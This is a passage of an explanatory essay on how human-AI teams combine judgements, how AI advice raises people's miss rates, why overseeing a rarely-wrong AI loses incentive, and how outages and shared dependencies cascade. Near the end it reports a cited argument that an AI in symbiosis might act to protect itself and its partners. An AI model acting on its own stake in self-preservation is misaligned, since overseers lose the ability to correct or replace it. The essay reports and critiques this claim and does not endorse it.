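When the person and the AI disagree, following whichever is more confident is not safe in every situation, even though the endoscopists' success suggests it as a rule. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for every rule of this kind.

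In Peng and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is yes, and a combination rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. Both the person and the AI are calibrated, so when one of them gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes in 70% of those cases. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two. This is a much lower standard than complementarity, yet they prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the person or essentially always follows the AI. It can depart from the one it follows only when the other is completely certain or, trivially, when the one it follows gives exactly 50%.

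A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail. The researcher and the AI estimate the probability of a hazard in 12 cases:

| Number of cases | Truth | Researcher's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | Hazard | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | Hazard | 100% | 70% |

The researcher and the AI are both calibrated. The researcher estimates a 40% chance of a hazard in five cases, two of which are hazards, and the AI estimates 70% in ten cases, seven of which are hazards. If each calls a case hazardous whenever the estimate is above 50%, the researcher is right on 10 cases and the AI on 9. Following the more confident of the two also gives 9 right answers, because in the three safe cases the AI's 70% is further from 50% than the researcher's 40%.

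If we add another 12 cases with the two columns of estimates swapped, the researcher and the AI are each right on 19 of the 24 cases, but the rule is right on only 18. Averaging the two estimates gets the same 18 right.

The rule fails because calibration describes an average. The AI's 70% is correct across all the cases where it estimates 70%, but its errors are concentrated in those where the researcher estimates 40%. A laboratory that had recorded both estimates together would have noticed that cases with this combination were always safe, and could have classified all 24 correctly.

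According to Peng and colleagues, other methods of combining judgements succeed because either the judgements are independent or somebody has learned from data how they relate to each other. They favour learning from data because nobody can generally ensure that a person's judgements and an AI's are independent.

They also suggest giving one part the main responsibility and letting the other overrule it only when certain. But people who feel certain are often wrong. When the endoscopists' confidence was very high, their diagnoses were still wrong 15% of the time.

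The theorem rules out a guarantee, but combining the two can still bring a gain in a particular setting, so the theorem is compatible with the three successful clinical studies. It applies to rules that always give the same answer for the same two probabilities, on yes-or-no questions where accuracy is the only goal. It does not cover tossing a coin to choose between the person and the AI. The coin's accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can't be worse than the less accurate of the two or better than the more accurate one.

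### A proposed limit on error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a different limit. They argue that if the error correlation reaches a threshold ρ*, no rule based on the two answers and their confidence can achieve complementarity. If a₁ is the higher accuracy and a₂ the lower, their approximation simplifies to

ρ* ≈ (a₂ − a₁ + a₁ × a₂) / (1 − a₂).

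When both parts have the same accuracy a, the threshold becomes a² / (1 − a). It is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, passes 1 at about 62%, and reaches 3.2 at 80%. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out for two parts that are right 80% of the time.

According to a footnote, the formula holds only near chance accuracy (50%), and more accurate parts require further terms. But the main text says that two parts with 80% accuracy can complement each other only if their error correlation is below 0.8, a figure based on the shortcut ρ* ≈ a, which also holds only near 50%. It also says that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, although both the formula and the shortcut give a higher threshold as accuracy rises, which would make complementarity easier.

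Counting disagreements shows why an error correlation of 0.8 can't be a general limit on complementarity. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. They disagree on 3.2% of cases. If the hybrid settles 60% of those correctly, its accuracy is 80.3%, which is a tiny gain but still complementarity. The proof sketch by Guo and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. It places the threshold where the best possible rule does no better than always following whichever of the two is more accurate. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, that means the rule settles disagreements no better than a coin toss, which in their model happens only as the correlation approaches 1.

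The data support a weaker claim, that high correlation leaves less to gain, as a lower ceiling would suggest. They cover 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI on a task with 16 image categories, where the correlation threshold was about 0.19. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points from combining answers. The other 1,847 gained an average of 0.3 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Some of those pairs may still have gained, because 0.3 points is only an average.

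### What happens on average

In most experiments, the person settles the disagreement. That was true of more than 95% of the systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It reports each result as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 370 results, hybrids scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the two parts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39 below. The comparison with the better part varied widely:

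| Results included | Hybrid compared with the better part |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person more accurate than AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |

The gain on content-creation tasks comes from only 34 results and may be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

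One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The meta-analysis suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

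That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer in half of the disagreements in which it is right, and in a fifth of those in which it is wrong. If the person is right 80% of the time, the AI 70%, and their errors are uncorrelated, the hybrid scores 82% and beats both the person and the AI. If the accuracies are reversed, the hybrid scores 79%, below the AI's 80%. People who tend to keep their own answers end up about as accurate as they would be alone, which helps only when they are more accurate than the AI. The seven clinical studies are consistent with this, since the hybrid beat both the clinicians and the AI only in the three where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI.

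Newer evidence only partly changes this conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in experiments from 2022 and 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested classification systems.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, addressed that objection with a new meta-analysis limited to generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI systems scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because the rest came from experiments that never tested the AI alone.

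AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another company did a similar check, though the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The new analysis still agrees with the earlier one, in which people did the searching, reading and extracting.

Hybrids did better in the new analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. If the AI does one subtask and the person another, neither checks the other's work, so the hybrid may become more accurate but lose the redundancy that helps make it resilient.

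### Learning when to trust the AI

Of the 74 papers in the earlier meta-analysis, only 10 included experiments that gave people feedback on who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that the benefit of feedback was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, human-AI systems scored 0.30 higher than the better of the person or the AI alone, although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 lower. None of the experiments compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

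The result fits Peng and colleagues' theorem, because feedback is one way to learn how the person's and the AI's judgements are related. An explanation can make an answer more persuasive, but people need to know the outcomes to learn which explanations accompany correct answers.

What people learn about an AI may stop being true during a disturbance. Suppose a researcher is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. If the researcher adopts half of the AI's correct advice and a fifth of its wrong advice, their combined accuracy is 82%. An unfamiliar set of chemicals then reduces the AI's accuracy to 50%, while the researcher's stays at 80%. If their errors remain uncorrelated and the researcher's habits don't change, their combined accuracy falls to 77%, so the researcher would do better to ignore the AI. To benefit from the AI, the researcher would have to adopt less than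 an eighth of its wrong advice. An average over ordinary cases would not show this loss, so a laboratory that claims resilience has to count corrections and harmful interventions during the disturbance.

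## How seeing the AI's answer changes the person's errors

In most hybrids, the person sees the AI's answer before deciding, which can change the errors they make. A researcher who would have looked twice at a bench may look once if the AI has reported nothing.

The conditional miss rate, c (the share of the AI's misses that the researcher also misses), includes this influence if the laboratory measures it while the researcher is using the AI. If work stops for every AI alarm, then

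hybrid's miss rate = pA × c.

If the AI misses 30% of hazards (pA) and the researcher misses 20% of those (c), the hybrid misses 6% of all hazards, which matches Radpour's figure. The hybrid beats the AI alone whenever c is below 100%. It beats the researcher alone when c is below pH / pA, where pH is the share of hazards the researcher misses when working alone. Here that limit is 20% / 30%, or about 67%. If the AI misses fewer hazards than the researcher, the limit is above 100%, so the hybrid beats the researcher whatever c is.

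The 67% is also the most that shared difficulty can explain. Without the AI, the researcher misses 20 of 100 hazards. If all 20 are among the 30 that the AI misses, c is 67%. A higher c means that the researcher now misses more hazards than they did without the AI.

A laboratory can separate the two causes by measuring c twice on the AI's misses, once when the researcher works unaided and once when the researcher can see the AI's output. If the unaided figure is above 20%, the errors are correlated. Any further rise comes from seeing the output.

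Average accuracy changes little with c when the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the person's c rises from 20% to 100%, accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99%, even though the person no longer catches any of the AI's errors. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures in this way.

### Five levels of dependence from nuclear engineering

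Nuclear engineers have long had to guess at c for people who check each other's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, proposed five levels of dependence between two tasks, and the final edition of 1983 kept them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one formula. If k is the ordinary probability of failing the second task, the probability of failing it after the first task has failed is

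k + a × (1 − k),

where a is the degree of dependence. Applied to a researcher who ordinarily misses 20% of hazards, with the AI's miss as the first failure, the levels give:

| Level | Degree of dependence, a | c | Hybrid misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 31% | 9.4% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 30% |

At high dependence the hybrid is only 2 points better than the researcher alone. At complete dependence it is 10 points worse.

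The dependence levels are conventions for human tasks, and nobody derived them from data on people using AI. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable answers for power plants. They first set the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped these values because they put low dependence too far from independence. They wanted real data to replace the model wherever possible, and wrote of the handbook as a whole, "we hope that others will verify our speculations".

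Yang and Park report that analysts have instead used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. They made their own early estimates of *a* from student operators running a simulated reactor. The estimates ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, but each depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

The handbook's advice on choosing a level of dependence is still useful as a list of warning signs. Dependence tends to be higher when two tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. When in doubt, the analyst should choose the higher level.

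### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice provide measured values of c to use instead of conventional ones. These experiments usually count all wrong answers, not just missed hazards, so here c is the share of the AI's errors on which the person also ends up wrong.

Liu reports two such tasks. In an art task for non-experts, the AI gave misleading advice on 5 of 24 trials. On those trials, people were right 51% of the time without the advice and 34% with it, so c rose from 49% to 66%. In a dermatology task for professionals, accuracy on the misleading trials fell from 51% to 44%, so c rose from 49% to 56%. The smaller drop may not be due to expertise, because the tasks differed as well as the people.

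Because each comparison covers the same cases with and without the advice, the rise in c measures the AI's influence, not shared difficulty. Wrong advice made the non-experts lose about 34% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The professionals lost about 14%, which happens to match the handbook's moderate dependence. If wrong advice swayed the laboratory's researcher as much as it did the non-experts, c would rise from 20% to 47%, and the hybrid would miss about 14% of hazards instead of 6%. If it swayed the researcher only as much as the professionals, c would rise to 31%, and the hybrid would miss about 9%.

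Even these figures assume that work stops for every AI alarm. In Liu's tasks people could also reject good advice, and they often did. When they were wrong and the AI was right, the non-experts switched to its answer 31% of the time and the professionals only 10%. Suppose the researcher has the final say and behaves like one group or the other:

| Out of 100 hazards | Researcher like the non-experts | Researcher like the professionals |
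|---|---|---|
| Missed without the AI | 20 | 20 |
| Extra catches from correct advice | 4 | 1 |
| Extra misses from wrong advice | 8 | 3 |
| Missed with the AI | 24 | 22 |

Either researcher would do better without the AI. Wrong advice hurts them more than correct advice helps, so the hybrid does not meet one of the conditions in the theorem on settling disagreements. A better AI that missed only 10% of hazards would reverse the result, and the two researchers would then miss about 17 and 19.

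Resisting bad advice is a poor goal by itself. In the art task, people who stayed more accurate when the AI's advice was misleading tended to be less accurate when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. Some of them may have been ignoring the advice.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong on 66% of items and the online recruits on 75.5%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on such items. Tutors may also be better at the task unaided, so the 9.5-point gap doesn't prove that experience protects people from the AI's influence.

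Wrong advice can also stop people from asking for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in five experiments where the AI's advice was usually wrong, people with access to it almost never said they didn't know. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions and felt more confident than people without the AI, but got fewer answers right. In a laboratory, researchers who admit they are unsure can call a colleague, so if they stop admitting it, another safeguard is lost.

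### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse an AI's answer even when they pay close attention. Suppose a researcher sees a normal reading on a gas sensor, and an AI that uses the same sensor reports that the air is safe. The AI's report may make the researcher more confident, although both conclusions come from one reading. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

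Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI who each estimate a quantity, such as the concentration of a gas. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The person has precision τH, the AI has τA, and what everyone knew beforehand has τ0. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap simply adds the three precisions to get a total, T, and has an average squared error of

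1/T + 2 × λ × τA / T².

The first term would be the whole error if the evidence really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone 1/(τ0 + τA). With a prior precision of 1 and a human precision of 4, the formulas give:

| AI's precision | Overlap | Error, person alone | Error, AI alone | Error, person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
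| 4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.211 |

An AI as precise as the person gives complementarity as long as the overlap is below 0.9, while an AI with a precision of 16 requires an overlap below 0.154. The person still gains a great deal from the stronger AI, but that AI is so accurate that a little double-counting makes the hybrid worse than the AI alone. The two overlap limits correspond to correlations of 0.9 and about 0.31 between the two estimates' errors.

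In the last row, a weak AI increases the person's error. The AI adds almost no new information, but the person takes its agreement as confirmation. Someone who allowed for the overlap between the AI's answer and their own would have reduced the error very slightly, to 0.198. In this model, information never harms a person who uses it perfectly, so all the harm comes from how people combine the AI's answer with their own.

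Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person who neglects correlation. This conclusion holds only if people never learn which evidence they share with the AI.

### Distrust can protect people from a weak AI

A person who double-counts the AI's evidence but also distrusts it may end up giving it roughly the right weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add a number for trust, which multiplies the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence. At full trust the number is 1. If the person ignores the overlap, the AI makes them less accurate when its capability, meaning how informative its evidence is, falls below

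(trust + 2λ − 2) / trust × the person's capability.

At an overlap of 0.8, this limit is 60% of the person's capability at full trust and 20% at half trust. An AI a quarter as capable as the person would harm someone who trusts it fully but help someone at half trust. Distrust is a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes the hybrid when it is 1.62 times as capable as the person at full trust, and 1.41 times at half trust.

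Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, stated their confidence, and then answered again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the hybrid scored 85% and the AI alone 88%. With Llama, the difference between the hybrid and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

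The data rejected the hypothesis that people ignore overlap completely, but could not show how much of it they recognise. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker model, so double-counting could not have done much harm. The danger of a weak, redundant AI is still mostly a theoretical prediction.

The distrust on ChatBench is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, because the same people can both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. The dermatology professionals in Liu's study rejected nine tenths of the correct advice that would have helped them, and still gave up some of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong.

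### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

A person may also miss the AI's errors because looking for them is seldom rewarded. Bastani and Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker can make an effort to catch an AI's errors, but the employer can't observe that effort and pays for correct results. If the AI errs in 1 case out of 100, a worker who copies its answers still gets paid for the other 99.

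In a simple version of the model, a worker who catches a share e of the AI's errors bears a cost of e²/2 per case and receives a reward R for each correct result. More effort raises pay only when the AI is wrong, so the worker's best choice is e = p × R. To make the worker catch 80% of the errors, which keeps c at 20%, the employer must set R at 0.8 / p:

| AI errs in | Reward per correct result | Reward compared with the cost of the effort |
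|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 2.7 | 8 times |
| 1% of cases | 80 | 250 times |
| 0.1% of cases | 800 | 2,500 times |

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and the worker is indifferent to risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex schemes may slow this growth, but pay still rises without limit as long as it depends only on correctness.

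The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A fine for each error would create the same incentive at little cost to the employer, though few workers would accept a fine 2,500 times the cost of their effort. The model also leaves out professional pride and fear of an accident. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication, argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. It suggests that some employers will delay adoption, rely on the AI alone, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

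There is some evidence that people's effort does fall. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. People therefore give the least scrutiny to confident errors, which are the hardest to notice from the AI's output.

A human-AI system can make fewer errors in normal conditions even though the person has stopped checking the AI's answers. If the AI gets 30% of cases wrong and the worker catches most of those errors, 6% of cases might still end up wrong. If the AI's error rate then falls to 1% and the worker stops checking, only 1% end up wrong. But if unfamiliar cases push the AI's error rate back to 30% and the worker still isn't checking, all of those errors get through.

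### What might lower the conditional miss rate

Showing people more about the AI's answer does not reliably help them catch its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested advice that was right in 75% of trials, in four conditions. Between the plainest interface and the richest, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports these changes:

| | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| People accept correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
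| People override wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| c | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy over all trials | 62% | 67% |

Accuracy rose because people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The rise in c may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall. A laboratory that judged the interfaces by accuracy alone would choose the one with the higher c, and its accuracy would still be below the AI's 75%.

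Raising trust has the same drawback. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for ChatBench that used the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question to choose the answer more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while people chose it in 70%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With the weaker model, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, perhaps because people could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

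Paying people for accuracy works better, at least in part. In the experiments on "I don't know", people paid for accuracy consulted the AI less, overrode it more and gave more correct answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output and paying a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. In the simple model, if 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of 16 is enough to make the worker catch 80% of errors. The average payment is 0.64 per case, whether the AI's own error rate is 30% or 0.1%. This result assumes that workers are rational and can't tell planted errors from real ones. Workers who can tell them apart may collect the bonuses and let the AI's own errors through.

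Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another option, an AI with predictable weaknesses. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of all cases, and all of its errors fall within a known 5% of cases. Its error rate in those cases is 20%, and a reward of 4 for each correct result there motivates the same effort as a reward of 80 across all cases. This calculation shows why the idea is attractive, but it doesn't measure any effect on c, and a disturbance may cause errors outside the known 5%.

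Letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident saves even more effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy did this and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond dividing the cases this way. But c rises to 100% for the AI's confident errors, because nobody checks them. The policy may work well in ordinary conditions and fail badly when a disturbance makes the AI confidently wrong.

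The most direct remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer, and not let them switch afterward. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends combining these independent human answers with the AI's, and reports that this improves accuracy. In Liu's tasks, removing the AI's influence would bring c back to 49%, from 66% for the non-experts and 56% for the professionals. No other remedy has been shown to reduce c as much on those tasks, but this estimate comes from comparing answers with and without advice, not from a trial of the remedy.

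Having the researcher and the AI answer separately does not prevent the errors that both would make anyway. The researcher must also inspect every case without help, so a laboratory that bought the AI to save the researcher's time would save much less of it.

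## When one part fails and the other must take over

Besides giving wrong answers, either part of a human-AI system can become unavailable, as when an AI service goes offline for a day or a researcher falls ill. The other part then has to do the whole job, and if it also drops out before the first returns, nobody is checking for hazards. How long the system lasts before that happens depends on how often each part fails, how quickly it comes back, and how well the other works alone.

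### A model of takeover and repair

Suppose the researcher and the AI can each do the whole job, including stopping the work. Each fails at a rate of f per day and, after failing, returns at a rate of r per day. If f = 0.01 and r = 1, each works for an average of 100 days before failing and returns after an average of one day.

When one partner fails, the other may become more likely to fail too. The researcher gets tired from having to inspect every bench, or the AI runs with nobody to correct its inputs. Suppose the remaining partner's failure rate rises by a factor of k, from f to kf, until the other returns.

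Let T be the average time until both are down, starting with both working, and S the average time until both are down once only one is working. With two parts that can fail, the first failure comes after 1/(2f) days on average, so

T = 1/(2f) + S.

Either the failed part now returns or the survivor fails. One of these happens after 1/(kf + r) days on average. With probability r/(kf + r) it is the return, and the hybrid is back where it started, so

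S = 1/(kf + r) + r/(kf + r) × T.

Putting the second equation into the first and solving for T gives

T = (kf + r + 2f) / (2kf²).

A single part lasts 1/f days, so the hybrid outlasts it exactly when

k < 2 + r/f.

| Strain on the survivor | Average time until both are down | How long the survivor lasts if its partner never returns |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 5,150 days | 100 days |
| k = 20 | 305 days | 5 days |
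| k = 102 | 100 days | 1 day |
| Neither can work alone | 50 days | 0 days |

Without strain, the hybrid lasts more than 50 times as long as a single part. In the last row, the researcher and the AI depend on each other, so the hybrid stops as soon as either fails, like a series system. It lasts half as long as a researcher or an AI that never came to depend on the other.

The limit on k also applies to the share of time a system is working, provided somebody repairs each part separately. A single part is down about 1% of the time. The hybrid is down about 0.01% of the time if k = 1 and 0.2% if k = 20, and it reaches 1% when k = 102.

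Quick repairs make up for some strain. If a failed part came back after four hours instead of a day, the hybrid with k = 20 would last 1,555 days instead of 305.

The strain may also fall on only one part. If the researcher fails 20 times as often without the AI, but the AI copes just as well without the researcher, the hybrid lasts about 577 days. If the researcher can't work without the AI at all, the hybrid lasts 100 days, the same as the AI alone. One common cause of a high k is gradual loss of skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a dependence on AI that people cannot reverse.

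In the model, every day of an outage is equally risky. But people tire as an outage goes on, so a ten-day outage may be more than ten times as dangerous as a one-day outage.

### Failed handovers and shared shocks

The formula assumes that the part still working always takes over successfully. If one handover in 100 fails, the 5,150 days drop to about 2,570, and if one in 20 fails, they drop to about 860.

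A single event can also disable both parts. A flood might close the building and cut the power to the AI's cameras. Such common-cause failures do to a hybrid's lifetime what shared errors do to its accuracy. If β is the share of each part's failures that hit both at once, then

T = (kf + r + 2(1 − β)f) / (f × ((2 − β)kf + βr)).

With no strain and β = 5%, the hybrid lasts about 1,480 days instead of 5,150. When failures are separate, the hybrid stops only if the second comes within about a day of the first, which happens about 1% of the time. A shared shock makes both parts fail at once. With these figures, one arrives every 2,000 days on average, so the hybrid's average life can't exceed 2,000 days, however fast the repairs.

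Shared shocks matter much less if the surviving part is already under severe strain. With k = 20, a β of 5% only shortens the hybrid's life from 305 days to 277. A laboratory in that position would gain more from training its researchers to work without the AI than from giving the AI its own power supply.

### How well people take over

Handovers have been studied most in partly automated cars, which let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers in a simulator got either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse.

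Average reaction times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 seconds to almost 26. Those busy with another task were slower and varied more. A car that allowed everyone 10 seconds would have given most of them enough time, but not the slowest.

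Drivers also need time to return to normal driving after they take back the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. In the model's terms, k is highest just after the handover.

Practice seems to help drivers take over from automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviews 129 studies. Drivers took over faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a phone or another device.

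These experiments are a good guide to handovers that take seconds, but less useful for predicting how a researcher would manage a week without an AI. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is closer to that situation. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

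The recovery doesn't show that they had learned to manage without the AI. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of them had probably got ChatGPT back. The ban also came only months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had relied on it for long.

### What outages of AI services have in common

On 11 December 2024, an outage disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, new monitoring software had overloaded the system that manages its servers. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded system to remove the software, so the failure slowed its own repair. The model leaves out this effect because it treats r as fixed.

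Using a second AI company as a backup protects against some outages, but not those at a supplier both companies share. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites. ChatGPT and Claude come from rival companies and run different models, but both relied on Cloudflare, so both became unreachable for many users.

Backups can also fail because everyone turns to them at once. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had outages on the same day in June 2024. TechCrunch, a technology news site, suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. Nobody confirmed this, but it would show how a service that works well on an ordinary day can fail when its competitor does.

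### When many people rely on one AI

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have their own AI, and each AI is down 1% of the time. About 10 laboratories are without a working AI at any moment. A pool of spare inspectors that can cover 30 laboratories will almost always be large enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 laboratories use the same AI, which is also down 1% of the time. The calculation for any one laboratory doesn't change as long as its own researcher can cope. The average number of laboratories without an AI is still 10, but the actual number is now zero 99% of the time and 1,000 the other 1%. During an outage, the spare inspectors can cover 30 laboratories, and the other 970 have to manage alone. A laboratory that had counted on borrowing staff would have a much higher k than it expected.

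A shared model can also fail without going offline. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when AI agents share a flaw, their agreement looks like successful checking. Until somebody notices the failure, nobody starts the repair or hands the job to a person, so r is zero.

Fewer people may prepare for outages as outages become rarer. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection. People can keep the ability to live without AI, which costs them a share of their offspring in every generation. Those who don't keep it have no offspring in a generation when the AI fails. The share of people who stay independent tends towards

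probability that the AI fails in a generation / cost of independence,

up to a maximum of 100%. If independence costs 30%, then 20% of people stay independent when the AI fails in 6% of generations, but only 10% do when it fails in 3%. Selection over human generations is far too slow to describe an office or a laboratory. An employer who has to pay for practice without the AI faces a similar choice, though, and has less reason to pay when the last outage was years ago.

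### Cascades between networks that need each other

People and AI systems also depend on each other through networks. Data centres need electricity, and the people who run the grid may need software that runs in data centres. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) showed that two such networks can collapse much more suddenly than either would alone. The paper cites the 2003 Italian blackout, in which power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network that controlled the grid, and more power stations then shut down.

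In a model of two interdependent networks, each node in one network depends on a particular node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. Those losses cut more nodes off from the second network's main cluster, so their partners in the first network also fail, and the cycle repeats until the damage stops spreading.

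Suppose the connections in each network are random and each node has four on average. A single large network of this kind keeps a main cluster until about 75% of its nodes have failed, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. With two interdependent networks, the share p of nodes that survive the initial failure and the share P that still work at the end satisfy

P = p × (1 − e^(−4P))².

If 38% of the nodes fail at first, about 37% still work at the end, but if 39% fail at first, none do. Someone who watched the damage grow from 30% to 38% would have little warning of the total collapse at 39%.

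The model is severe because it assumes that every node depends on the other network and that nobody repairs anything. In later work, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual when enough nodes can work without a partner. A hospital that can run on paper records for a few days is such a node. Reliance on one AI model is worse than the theory assumes, because thousands of organisations share a single partner and its failure hits all of them in the first step of the cascade.

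### Does needing each other make a system stable?

Some writers expect a mutually beneficial symbiosis between people and AI to be stable because each will need the other. *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism* claims that symbiosis is the only structurally stable arrangement in which people remain meaningful agents. *Instrumental Convergence and Human Extinction* suggests that an AI that saw itself as part of a symbiosis might help prevent nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research, to protect itself and its human partners.

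The takeover model shows why having a reason to keep a partner isn't the same as being able to survive its loss. If k = 20, a survivor whose partner never returns lasts only five days, so each has a strong reason to protect the other. But the same strain cuts the hybrid's life from 5,150 days to 305. The reason to protect a partner can reduce f if it stops one from attacking the other, and can raise r if it makes them hurry to help, but it can't prevent a flood or enable the survivor to work alone.

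Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, gives a formal definition of symbiosis. It uses a quantity κ, the useful work a system does per unit of information that it preserves. Two systems A and B are symbiotic over a long enough period if

κ(A, coupled) ≥ κ(A, separate) and κ(B, coupled) ≥ κ(B, separate),

and at least one of them strictly gains. Fagan argues that the pair then becomes more efficient as a whole, and that each partner buffers the other against small fluctuations.

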